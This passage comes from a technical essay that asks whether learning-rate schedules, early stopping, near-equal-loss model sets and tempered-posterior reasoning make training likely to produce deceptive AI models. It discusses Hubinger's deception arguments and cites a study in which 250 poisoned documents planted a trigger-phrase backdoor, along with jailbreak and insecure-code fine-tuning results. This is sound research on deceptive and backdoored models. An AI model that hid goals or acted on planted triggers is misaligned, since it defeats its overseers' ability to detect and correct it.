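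They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences in this language, with either a constant or a decaying learning rate. Decay helped more for cities with more varied names, though the correlation was moderate (0.39). For cities with predictable names, the average loss was slightly higher with decay than without. So the schedule affected which parts of the same text the network learned best.

### Predicting the loss from the schedule

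Hoffmann and colleagues could leave the schedule out of their formula for the loss because they fitted it to complete cosine runs, but Luo and colleagues point out that it does not carry over well to other schedules or to runs that stop early. Their own formula for a network of fixed size is

L = L₀ + A/S^α − (reduction from decay),

where S is the sum of the learning rates so far. The last term grows with each cut in the rate, but the benefit of a cut takes some further training to appear. They fitted the formula to two or three schedules for networks with 25 to 400 million parameters. It then predicted the loss curves of other schedules with an average error of about 0.004 to 0.005 nats. When they searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss, they found one that resembled warmup-stable-decay, and it beat the cosine schedule in an actual run.

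*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out the best schedule for a simpler learner, kernel regression trained in a single pass. Every step adds noise in proportion to the square of the learning rate, and later steps gradually remove it. The rate should fall from the beginning for easy tasks, but stay at the highest stable value for most of the run for hard ones, because the learner needs a large sum of learning rates to make enough progress. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) extends this approach to schedules that also change the batch size, and tests it on a 300-million-parameter network.

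Weight decay also acts partly through the schedule. It shrinks the parameters, so a step of a given size changes them proportionally more. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared runs in which the ratio of learning rate to parameter size followed the same course. In all 26 comparisons, the loss curves differed by less than 0.005 nats on average, while changing only the random seed made a difference of 0.011 to 0.016 nats. They could also reproduce the loss curve of a run with weight decay in a run without it, by adjusting the learning rate to match the ratio.

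### Stopping on a quadratic loss

How far a run gets along a valley floor depends on when it stops. The effect is easy to calculate if the loss is quadratic:

L(w) = ½ Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the best value of parameter i and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. The gradient is λᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*), so each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηλᵢ. A parameter that starts at zero has therefore covered the fraction

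1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)^t

of the distance after t steps. The table gives this fraction for η = 0.1. The last column is for ridge regularisation, explained below.

| Curvature λ | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Ridge, κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 63% | 9% |

In a single pass the gradients are noisy, but for linear regression on fresh examples the fractions still hold on average.

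Curvature depends partly on how often a parameter affects the predictions. A parameter that affects them in only one text in a thousand has a thousandth of the curvature it would have if it had the same effect in every text. Training may therefore stop when the network has fully learned the common patterns but barely started learning the rare ones. In rare situations, the network's behavior would then depend largely on its starting parameters. AdamW should weaken this effect because it takes relatively larger steps for parameters with small gradients.

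Ridge regularisation adds a penalty of ½κ Σ wᵢ² to the loss, which pulls the parameters towards zero much as weight decay does. The penalised loss is lowest when each parameter is a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the way from zero to wᵢ*. With κ = 1/(ηt), or 0.01 for 1,000 steps, these fractions are fairly close to those of the stopped run. Both methods learn the steep directions almost fully and the flat ones hardly at all.

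In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved that for linear regression trained with very small steps, the expected error in the parameters is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge solution, whenever training stops. But no value of κ makes the fractions equal in every direction.

### Early stopping as approximate Bayesian inference

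The ridge solution is also the most probable setting of the parameters under a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and a larger κ means a narrower prior. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference*, interpret stopping itself in Bayesian terms. Suppose that a developer draws the starting parameters from a prior and trains for t steps. Since the starting point is random, the end point is too. So t steps of training define a distribution q_t over networks, and one run is one draw from it. To measure how well q_t approximates the true posterior, they use a standard inequality:

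ln P(D) ≥ average of ln P(D, w) under q_t + entropy of q_t.

The approximation improves as the right-hand side approaches ln P(D). Training raises the first term by fitting the networks to the data, but it usually lowers the entropy, which measures how spread out the networks are. In the quadratic example, each step multiplies the spread in direction i by 1 − ηλᵢ. After 1,000 steps, q_t still has 90% of its original width where the curvature is 0.001, and almost none where it is 1. The best time to stop is when the sum of the two terms is highest.

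On a small dataset of house prices, this sum peaked at about the same number of training steps as performance on held-out data. It was a poor guide to network size. On handwritten digits, it began to fall beyond 30 hidden units, although 300 gave the best test results. Maclaurin and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in gradient descent makes q_t a good approximation, and that q_t soon shrinks to a small part of the true posterior. They argue only that it is a better approximation than the single point where a fully trained network ends up.

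In the house-price example, further training would have made the predictions for new data worse. Developers traditionally prevent this with early stopping. They track the loss on a held-out validation set and stop when it no longer improves. Pretraining instead usually ends when the computing budget runs out. That budget depends on money and hardware, so there is no reason to expect the run to end when q_t is closest to the posterior. The quadratic calculation still applies, because it requires only the number of steps.

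### Effects beyond the loss

Fine-tuning can reveal differences between pretrained networks that the pretraining loss does not. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained networks of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. For a network with 1 billion parameters and 140 training tokens per parameter, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. With 20 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning for every network, but 0.5 or 0.6 gave the lowest pretraining loss for all but the largest. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), a summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, they add that networks with similar pretraining losses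 can perform differently after fine-tuning.

Longer pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning on instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on science questions. They did not see this drop in OLMo-7B, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

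The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run, so the later ones also had a lower learning rate. To separate the effect of more tokens from that of a lower rate, Springer and colleagues trained networks with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and decayed the rate to zero in every run. When they added the same amount of random noise to the parameters, the networks trained on more tokens still lost more of their accuracy.

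Curvature is one possible explanation. If fine-tuning moves a network a distance Δ in a direction with curvature λ, the pretraining loss rises by roughly ½λΔ², so the same move raises the loss more when the curvature is higher. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimated curvature from how much a model's predictions changed when random noise was added to its parameters. In two models trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the estimate stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply during decay. In one of them, SmolLM3, fine-tuning also began to erase more of the model's earlier abilities at the same point in training.

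Rofin and colleagues therefore blame learning-rate decay rather than the number of tokens alone, though they admit that their evidence is correlational. The controlled runs by Springer and colleagues suggest that the number of tokens also matters, since the learning rate fell to zero in all of them.

Two other experiments changed the schedule directly. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, left out the decay phase. Compared with the best decaying schedule, this raised the pretraining loss by 0.071 nats for a 1-billion-parameter model and by 0.127 for an 8-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning, however, the models trained without decay scored 0.3 and 1.1 percentage points higher on average. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, varied the length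 of the decay phase for a 60-million-parameter network. A decay over the last 20% of the run gave the lowest pretraining loss, but a decay over the last 5%, the shortest they tried, led to the least damage to the network's other abilities when it later learned to write code.

The gains after fine-tuning are sometimes small, and all of these networks are far smaller than the leading models. The experiments measured abilities and, in one case, harmful answers, but not goals. Still, they bear on Hubinger's worry about deception that arises in fine-tuning, because the effects of fine-tuning seem to depend on the learning rate, weight decay and length of the pretraining run.

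### Can the prior absorb these choices?

The set of possible results therefore depends on the training data and on the schedule, batch size, weight decay and stopping time. If D is the data and s is the settings, the quantity of interest is P(deceptive | D, s) rather than P(deceptive | D).

A defender of the view that training selects among hypotheses that fit the data can reply that the effects of the learning-rate schedule and stopping time change little about that view, because these settings are part of the inductive bias and can be included in the prior.

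For a quadratic loss this works exactly. Ali and colleagues show that after any number of gradient steps, linear regression is at the lowest point of the loss plus a penalty. In the notation used above, the strength of the penalty in direction i is

κᵢ = λᵢ / [(1 − ηλᵢ)^(−t) − 1].

After 1,000 steps with η = 0.1, the prior precision κᵢ is 0.0095 for a curvature of 0.001, 0.0058 for a curvature of 0.01, and practically zero for a curvature of 1. The stopped run therefore ends at the most probable parameters given the data and a Gaussian prior that is narrow in low-curvature directions and very wide in high-curvature ones. The learning rate and stopping time affect the result only through that prior.

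Even so, this prior is unusual because the curvatures depend on the data. In linear regression they depend only on the inputs, so a statistician could write the prior down before seeing any labels, but a different mixture of inputs would require a different prior. The result is also the single most probable solution, whereas Xu's counting argument assumes a random draw.

Nobody has proved anything similar for language model pretraining, where the curvature changes during the run and appears to depend on the learning rate. A useful prior has to be known before the run and hold for more than one dataset. We can always construct a suitable prior afterwards by dividing the probability that training produces each network by that network's likelihood, but this would work for any outcome, so it cannot predict one.

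Mingard and colleagues and Vyas and colleagues both found that batch size had small effects, which is some evidence that a single prior could serve for many settings, at least approximately. But the fine-tuning experiments show differences that the two groups' comparisons on ordinary inputs could miss.

Hubinger's simplicity argument compares the lengths of goals, which do not depend on the learning rate. We therefore could not use it to predict whether a longer decay phase would make deceptive models more or less likely.

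## Models with nearly equal loss and different behaviour

Anyone who wants to keep counting hypotheses can drop the requirement that they fit the data. In place of the version space, take every model whose population loss is within a small margin ε of the lowest that the network can reach:

V_ε = {h : L_pop(h) ≤ L_min + ε}.

A Rashomon set contains the models whose average loss is close to the lowest achievable. Statisticians named it after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The set is never empty, and its members may behave differently on rare or unseen inputs even though their average losses are almost the same.

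### Interpolation and saturation

Much of the theory of deep learning asks whether networks that have reached the lowest possible training loss also do well on new data. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this setting the interpolation regime. They argue that research on language models should turn to the saturation regime, in which a network has also reached the lowest possible loss on new data. Many different models can reach that minimum, so a low loss on new text from the same source as the training data doesn't show how a model handles prompts unlike any in that source.

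They distinguish three ways in which the loss can fail to determine a model:

- Functional non-identifiability: two models differ only in how they continue text that has zero probability in the source. Their population losses are exactly equal.
- ε-non-identifiability: the true distribution p has some property, but a model q with KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε lacks it. The excess loss of q is then at most ε, so the loss barely counts against it.
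- Parameter non-identifiability: two settings of the parameters compute the same function. The networks behave identically until someone fine-tunes them, and then they may learn different things.

Real pretraining runs stop short of the minimum, so ε-non-identifiability is the most relevant of the three. Reizinger and colleagues prove a case of it for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They use an artificial source of text whose perfect predictor has this ability. They then define a second model that makes the same predictions except after a prompt with n worked examples and a question, where it gives the second most probable answer a slightly higher probability than the first. Its excess loss is at most a constant times the probability of such a prompt, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. For any ε, a large enough n makes the excess loss less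 than ε, although the second model still ranks the wrong answer first after every such prompt.

The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would produce it. Reizinger and colleagues think inductive biases explain why real language models do learn in context.

### A rule that the loss does not test

The experiment used strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and all the a's come before the b's. A small network was trained for 50,000 epochs on all such strings of up to 256 letters, whereas single-epoch pretraining uses each example once.

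Only five of the 256 eight-letter prompts can begin a string of this kind. The researchers gave the network the other 251 and checked whether its completions at least made the numbers of a's and b's equal. The prompt abaaabab, for instance, needs two more b's. The researchers also trained two comparison networks with an extra loss term on completions of impossible prompts. These completions broke the equal-numbers rule for one network and followed it for the other.

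| Training | Loss on validation data | Equal numbers on impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Extra examples that break the rule | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Extra examples that keep the rule | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are close but not identical. The gap between the first two rows is smaller than the standard deviation among ordinary runs, which was 0.0011, so it would be hard to identify the network that ignored the rule from its loss alone. Results from ordinary training also ranged from 34% to 63% over 20 random seeds.

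The rule-breaking network roughly resembles a deceptive model, because it does well on the normal strings and badly elsewhere. But the researchers had to train it on impossible prompts to get that result, and no ordinary run scored 0%. The experiment shows that the network can produce all three behaviours at almost the same loss. It provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce the rule-breaking behaviour.

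### Exact ties and small costs

Suppose a deceptive model predicts exactly as an aligned model would until it sees news of an event that happened after developers collected its training text. No training example contains that news, so the two models have the same loss on every example, whether training lasts one epoch or a thousand.

If the situation occurs in the text, the deceptive model's population loss is higher by δK, where δ is the fraction of tokens affected and K is the extra loss, in nats, on each.

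For example, suppose that 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each reveal the difference, in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. Then

δ = 250 × 1,680 / 260 billion = 0.0000016,

and with K = 5 the deceptive model's loss is higher by δK = 0.000008 nats per token. Differences between random seeds are far larger. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats for a network with 50 million parameters, and *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) gives 0.0036 for its own small models. Nobody could find the deceptive model by comparing the average losses of two separate runs.

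With four million tokens per batch, the run has 65,000 batches, and only about one in 260 contains a revealing document. The loss on the others favours neither model. In a batch that does contain one, the deceptive model's average loss is higher by 1,680 × 5 / 4 million = 0.0021 nats, so the pressure against it is rare but fairly strong.

### What a few hundred documents can do

The document and token counts in this example come from experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, but K is invented. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied whether an outsider could plant a hidden behaviour in a model by adding documents to its pretraining text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make a model behave differently whenever a particular phrase appeared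 and normally otherwise, while 100 were not. The number of documents mattered much more than their share of the corpus, which fell from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

So training responded reliably to documents that hardly affect the average loss. This was possible because each update follows the gradient of its own batch. If ε were as large as the variation between seeds, the set V_ε would contain models with and without the planted behaviour, and we could not tell from V_ε that training nearly always produces models with it.

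A few hundred revealing examples might be enough to correct a deceptive model's behaviour in some rare situation, even in an enormous corpus, but a few hundred documents might also teach a model a harmful behaviour that ordinary tests miss. However, the planted documents all demonstrated one simple response to one phrase, and a hidden goal would be far more complex.

In a related test on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, Souly and colleagues continued training without any planted documents, and the planted behaviour slowly weakened. The rule about 32 in the number game could not weaken in this way. In a network, the same parameters affect the outputs for many inputs, so an update on ordinary text can also change what the network does in situations absent from that text. When two behaviours have exactly equal loss, the data do not directly favour either one, but training may still alter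 the network's behaviour.

### Changes during a single run

Models with nearly equal loss can also be successive checkpoints of one training run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of the open models Olmo 3 and Apertus, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on small tests where continuing a pattern in the prompt gives the wrong answer. One prompt contains three solved arithmetic problems with the answers 1, 2 and 3, followed by the unsolved problem 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of the correct 8.

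On this test, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its pretraining loss and its errors on ordinary benchmarks both fell smoothly. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, 20 billion more tokens at that stage should lower the loss by only about 0.0002 nats.

Wen, Wu and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for the switching. A single training step barely changed the answers, even at a high learning rate, so the behaviour was not switching from step to step. Averaging the parameters of five successive checkpoints reduced the switching but did not eliminate it. They suggest that shallow and general mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which prevails. In a small trial, they could push one checkpoint towards either behaviour by choosing the text for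 further training. Larger models generalised more often but showed the same switching on harder tasks.

After fine-tuning, their checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens generalised better than both the one from 4.9 trillion and the final model. They also fine-tuned checkpoints on insecure computer code, which can lead a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The harmful behaviour spread further in some checkpoints than in others.

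They mostly failed to predict general behaviour from simplicity. They used a model's activations and gradients to compute several measures of how complex its solution was, and none worked reliably across datasets. Checkpoints that generalised well could look simple or complex. Hubinger's argument, however, is about program length, which is different from these measures.

### Differences between random seeds

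McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed early on that models with similar scores can behave differently. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the kind they were trained on. On questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Hubinger cites this result as evidence for high path dependence.

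Runs that start from different random parameters do become similar in some respects. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2024) found that the losses of five small models on individual tokens had correlations above 0.95 for most of training, and that the models grew more similar towards the end. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) also reports highly consistent training across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs.

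But models that agree on average can still disagree on rare tokens. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The loss fell throughout training, yet the predictions diverged sharply for a while before slowly converging again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest barely did. The finished models agreed well on frequent tokens, but on infrequent ones they agreed less than before training, when all of them gave nearly uniform predictions. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, so models of today's size may agree better.

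In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found large differences on unusual prompts between models given the same safety training. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 adversarial prompts, and calculated how closely the models' failure rates matched. The models had a billion parameters each and were pretrained on 25 corpora, with three seeds per corpus.

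| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same corpus, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the corpus nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Which prompts a model failed on therefore depended much more on the pretraining run than on the corpus, although the overall failure rate depended more on the corpus. The researchers also repeated one run twice with its original seed, and the new models matched each other barely better than models with different seeds did. Tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic were apparently enough to change the outcome.

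These models may have had different losses. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, matched the losses closely, but in an artificial setting. They pretrained 278 small networks on geometric statements about cities, then fine-tuned them on a new geometric task. For 266 of the networks, they also fine-tuned the checkpoint at which the held-out loss first reached 0.960, give or take 0.005. Their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities still ranged from 8% to 45%.

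They then took a network that generalised well and trained two that generalised poorly to copy its internal representation of the cities. After fine-tuning, their accuracy rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to imitate the good network's predictions instead left accuracy near 7%, even though the predictions became more alike. Networks that make similar predictions on pretraining text can therefore respond very differently to the same fine-tuning, which matters if deception is more likely to arise during fine-tuning than during pretraining.

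### Choosing ε

The arguments about deceptive models don't need to start from the assumption that models fit their data exactly. Two models that both fit imperfectly can have almost the same loss and still behave differently in a rare situation. Something other than average performance must then explain which one training produces. But the ratio of prior probabilities also needs a definite set of candidates for its denominator, and V_ε has no natural boundary.

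*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) recommends choosing the margin by checking accuracy on held-out data, and finds a best value of 0.016 in one example. This works when there is a score to improve, but nobody has a comparable score for deception, and the obvious candidates for ε differ widely. The last column of the table shows how often a model could do 5 nats worse on a token and still belong to V_ε, if its predictions were otherwise as good as possible.

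| ε, in nats per token | Origin of the value | Tokens with a loss of 5 extra nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000008 | The example with 250 documents | 1 in 620,000 |
| 0.003 | Differences between seeds in small models | 1 in 1,700 |
| 0.075 | Chinchilla's distance from its minimum | 1 in 67 |

V_ε would exclude Chinchilla itself with either of the smaller values, but with the largest it would include models that make a serious error in almost every paragraph.

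A larger ε also makes the typical member of the set worse. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, proved for yes-or-no classification that the set grows very quickly with ε and that, with enough data, its average member has a loss about ε above the minimum. The same happens with a quadratic loss, where for 1,000 parameters the volume of settings within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^500. Over 99% of that volume has an excess loss between 0.99ε and ε, so a model picked at random from it would almost certainly have close to the highest loss allowed.

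Suppose now that aligned and deceptive models occupy two separate regions of this kind, with the same shape, and that the best deceptive model has a loss 0.000008 nats higher than the best aligned one. The volume of deceptive models divided by the volume of aligned ones is

(1 − 0.000008/ε)^500.

This is 0.26 for ε = 0.003 and 0.95 for ε = 0.075. A model chosen at random from V_ε would be deceptive 21% of the time with the smaller margin and 49% of the time with the larger one, although the models and their losses are the same.

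## Weighting hypotheses by their loss

The problem with V_ε is that it counts a model just inside its boundary as much as the best model but ignores a model just outside. One could keep the counting arguments and avoid this cutoff by including every model and giving each a weight that falls as its loss rises.

### From prior odds to posterior odds

Let L(h) be the average loss of hypothesis h over the n tokens of the training text, and give h the weight

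P(h) × exp(−βnL(h)),

where P(h) is its prior and β sets how heavily the loss counts. (This β has nothing to do with the exponent in the Chinchilla formula.) Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives a probability distribution called a tempered posterior, or Gibbs posterior. The total loss nL(h) equals −ln P(D | h), so with β = 1 the exponential is simply the likelihood and the formula is Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature* (2019) describes the same family of distributions by a temperature, 1/β. At a very high temperature the distribution is close to the prior, and at a very low one it concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest loss.

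To compare a deceptive model with an aligned one, divide one weight by the other. The sum cancels, and taking logarithms gives

log posterior odds = log prior odds − βnΔL,

where ΔL is the deceptive model's loss minus the aligned model's.

Suppose that β = 1, that the run uses 30 trillion tokens, and that the deceptive model's loss is higher by a billionth of a nat per token. Then

βnΔL = 3 × 10¹³ × 10⁻⁹ = 30,000 nats,

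or about 43,000 bits. The deceptive model would need a prior 2^43,000 times as high as the aligned model's just to break even. Yet the gap is about three million times smaller than the differences between small models trained from different random seeds.

If ΔL is exactly zero, the last term vanishes and the posterior odds equal the prior odds, whatever β and n are. This is the version-space argument again. In the number game, the surviving rules all had zero loss, and the others had infinite loss and therefore zero weight.

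The formula also removes the dependence on ε. With β = 1, the 250 revealing documents in the earlier example count against the deceptive model by 250 × 1,680 × 5 = 2.1 million nats, and a single one counts for 8,400. We still have to choose β, but it is supposed to describe the training process, so we may be able to estimate it.

### Gradient noise as heat

The usual estimate treats the noise in the gradients as heat. Take one parameter x with loss ax²/2, where a is the curvature. Let s² be the variance of the gradient noise from a single token, B the number of tokens in a batch and η the learning rate. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa and adds noise with variance η²s²/B. The variance v of x settles where these two effects balance:

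v = (1 − ηa)²v + η²s²/B, so v ≈ ηs²/(2aB) when ηa is small.

A tempered posterior with a flat prior gives x a weight of exp(−βnax²/2), which is a bell curve with variance 1/(βna). The two variances are equal if

βn = 2B/(ηs²).

In this sense the temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) found that, with many parameters, SGD best approximates the true posterior at a constant learning rate of 2B/(ns²) in this notation, with s² averaged over the parameters. At that rate β is 1. In *Stochastic natural gradient descent draws posterior samples in function space*, Smith, Duckworth and colleagues (2018) derived a temperature of ηn/(2B) for a variant of gradient descent that rescales the gradients, which removes s² from the formula.

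In the formula, βn does not depend on the number of tokens, n, so β halves when n doubles. Once a run at a constant learning rate has settled down, further training does not give small differences in loss more weight, because new noise keeps disturbing what the network learned from earlier text.

Figures from an actual language model give a rough idea of the size. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, trained GPT-2 small on about 4.9 billion tokens. They approximated its optimiser by one that uses only the sign of each gradient. In that approximation, noise raises the loss by about 0.31 × σ × η in each steep direction, where σ is the noise in a batch gradient. With their values of σ (7 × 10⁻⁵) and the peak learning rate (6 × 10⁻⁴), this is 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ nats per direction. A tempered posterior gives 1/(2βn) per direction, so

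βn ≈ 38 million and β ≈ 0.008.

With this βn, a loss gap of a billionth of a nat changes the log odds by 0.04 instead of 30,000. Large runs use bigger batches, so their βn is probably higher, but there is little reason to assume that β is near 1.

Lowering the learning rate raises βn, as long as the network has time to adjust. When Liu and colleagues lowered the final learning rate in the GPT-2 experiment, the final loss fell linearly, as the heat analogy predicts. Below a final learning rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, the loss rose again. They attribute this to the learning rate decaying too fast for the network to stay in equilibrium.

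### Why one pass may not reach equilibrium

All of these estimates describe a run that has reached a steady state. Mandt and colleagues divide a run into three phases. In the first, the network searches for a minimum, and its behaviour is hard to describe in general terms. In the second, it is near a minimum and takes a fairly direct path downhill. In the third, it begins to sample from the steady-state distribution, which happens only when noise outweighs the average gradient. Pretraining ends while the loss is still falling, so in many directions the network may never reach the third phase.

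They also argue that sampling methods based on noisy gradients can produce at most one useful independent sample per pass over the data. A single pass would therefore be barely enough for one sample, even if the network started in the right region.

The network settles quickly along steep directions, but Liu and colleagues estimate from the GPT-2 measurements that only about 4% of its directions are steep. It drifts slowly along the flatter ones. If a model's goals depend mainly on flat directions, its starting point may matter more than the posterior.

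Barriers in the loss are another obstacle if deceptive and aligned models lie in separate valleys, because a run must then cross between the valleys many times to sample them in the right proportions. The time to escape a valley typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, so a real run would probably stay in the first deep valley it entered.

The spread in loss between random seeds suggests that this happens. For a quadratic loss with k steep directions in equilibrium, noise raises the loss by k/(2βn) on average. Fluctuations along the k directions mostly average out, so this increase varies between runs by only √(2/k) of its average size. The loss of models with 50 million parameters varies by about 0.0027 nats between seeds. If 4% of their directions were steep, k would be 2 million, and noise would have to raise the loss by 2.7 nats to cause that much variation. No properly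 trained language model has that much excess loss, so the runs must have ended up in somewhat different regions.

Even in a steady state, the distribution may not follow the loss. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) cites a result by Chaudhari and Soatto that the distribution follows the loss only if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) requires noise that changes slowly across parameter space and batches much smaller than the dataset. Pretraining batches are easily small enough, but it is doubtful that the noise changes slowly over a whole run. According to *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent in multilayer neural networks* (2025), networks in training should count as non-equilibrium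 systems because they are still moving from a random initial state to a trained one.

The tempered posterior therefore plausibly describes how a network's weights fluctuate within one valley of the loss landscape, but using it to predict whether training produces a deceptive model or an aligned one is a guess.

### Broad regions and singular learning theory

So far the formula has compared two individual models, but the arguments about deception concern whole classes. A class's total weight depends on its lowest loss and also on how much of parameter space comes close to that loss. For a quadratic loss with k parameters, the volume within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^(k/2). At β = 1, the margin that matters shrinks roughly as 1/n, so

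−ln(total weight) ≈ nL + (k/2) ln n,

where L is the lowest loss in the class.

In a neural network, many settings of the parameters compute the same function, so the volume shrinks more slowly than this. Singular learning theory, which grew out of Sumio Watanabe's work, replaces k/2 with a smaller number λ, the learning coefficient:

−ln(total weight) ≈ nL + λ ln n.

A region with a low λ is broad, and in that sense simple. Suppose a simple solution has a λ 1,000 lower than an accurate one, but a loss one millionth of a nat per token higher. After 1 billion tokens, the simple solution has more weight, because its advantage in breadth is about 20,700 nats and the loss gap is only 1,000. After 100 billion tokens, the accurate solution has more weight, because the loss gap has grown to 100,000 nats and the advantage in breadth only to about 25,300. Their weights are equal at about 24 billion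 tokens.

Over 30 trillion tokens, an advantage of 1,000 in λ amounts to 31,000 nats, roughly enough to offset a loss gap of a billionth of a nat per token. So a class of deceptive models that filled a broad enough region could dominate despite a slightly higher loss. Nobody has measured λ for such a class.

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory*, Vaintrob warns against relying on this formula for real networks. The formula is a theorem about a fixed network as n goes to infinity. For a network with very many parameters, the data needed to guarantee it may grow exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. The theorem also needs an exact singularity, meaning that changing some combinations of parameters must leave the loss exactly the same. A tiny imperfection in the network's solution removes the singularity, and the theory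 then predicts nothing unusual in the limit.

Vaintrob gives two cases where the predictions fail. The first is modular addition, where a different theory correctly predicts the results of experiments that approximate Bayesian learning. The total weight there comes mainly from each neuron being free to take its parameters from a whole distribution, rather than from any single valley around a singularity. The second is writing a large matrix as a product of two smaller ones. Singular learning theory gives the right answer if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components) are exactly zero and the others are well above zero. But in matrices from trained networks, the singular values decline gradually with no clear gap, and the theory gets even the rate of growth wrong.

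Vaintrob still values the measurements that researchers make under the theory's name. For example, an estimate of λ tracked the length of the algorithm that networks had learned for modular addition. Vaintrob objects to treating the limit as an explanation of such results. This objection applies even to ideal Bayesian learning, regardless of whether gradient descent resembles it.

### A formula that fits partly trained networks

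An experiment can bypass the question of equilibrium by checking directly whether a combination of prior and loss predicts what networks do. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, did this with small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. In one task, each training sequence was a series of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the network had to predict the next ball. It could do this in two ways:

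- A memorising predictor knows all D urns and works out which one the sequence came from.
- A generalising predictor counts the balls so far and estimates the proportions, which also works for urns it has never seen.

The other tasks were linear regression and classification, each with a similar pair of predictors. Every batch contained newly generated sequences, so training was single-pass, although the same urns kept coming up. The memorising predictor has the lower loss even on fresh sequences, because they all come from the D urns. But it has to store the urns, so it becomes more complex as D grows.

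After N training steps, the log odds of the memorising predictor against the generalising one are, according to their formula,

γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK.

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and ΔK is how much more complex that predictor is. Each predictor's complexity was estimated by compressing a program for it and raising the compressed size to a power. The network's predictions should then be an average of the two predictors' predictions, weighted by these odds. Only α, γ and the power had to be fitted.

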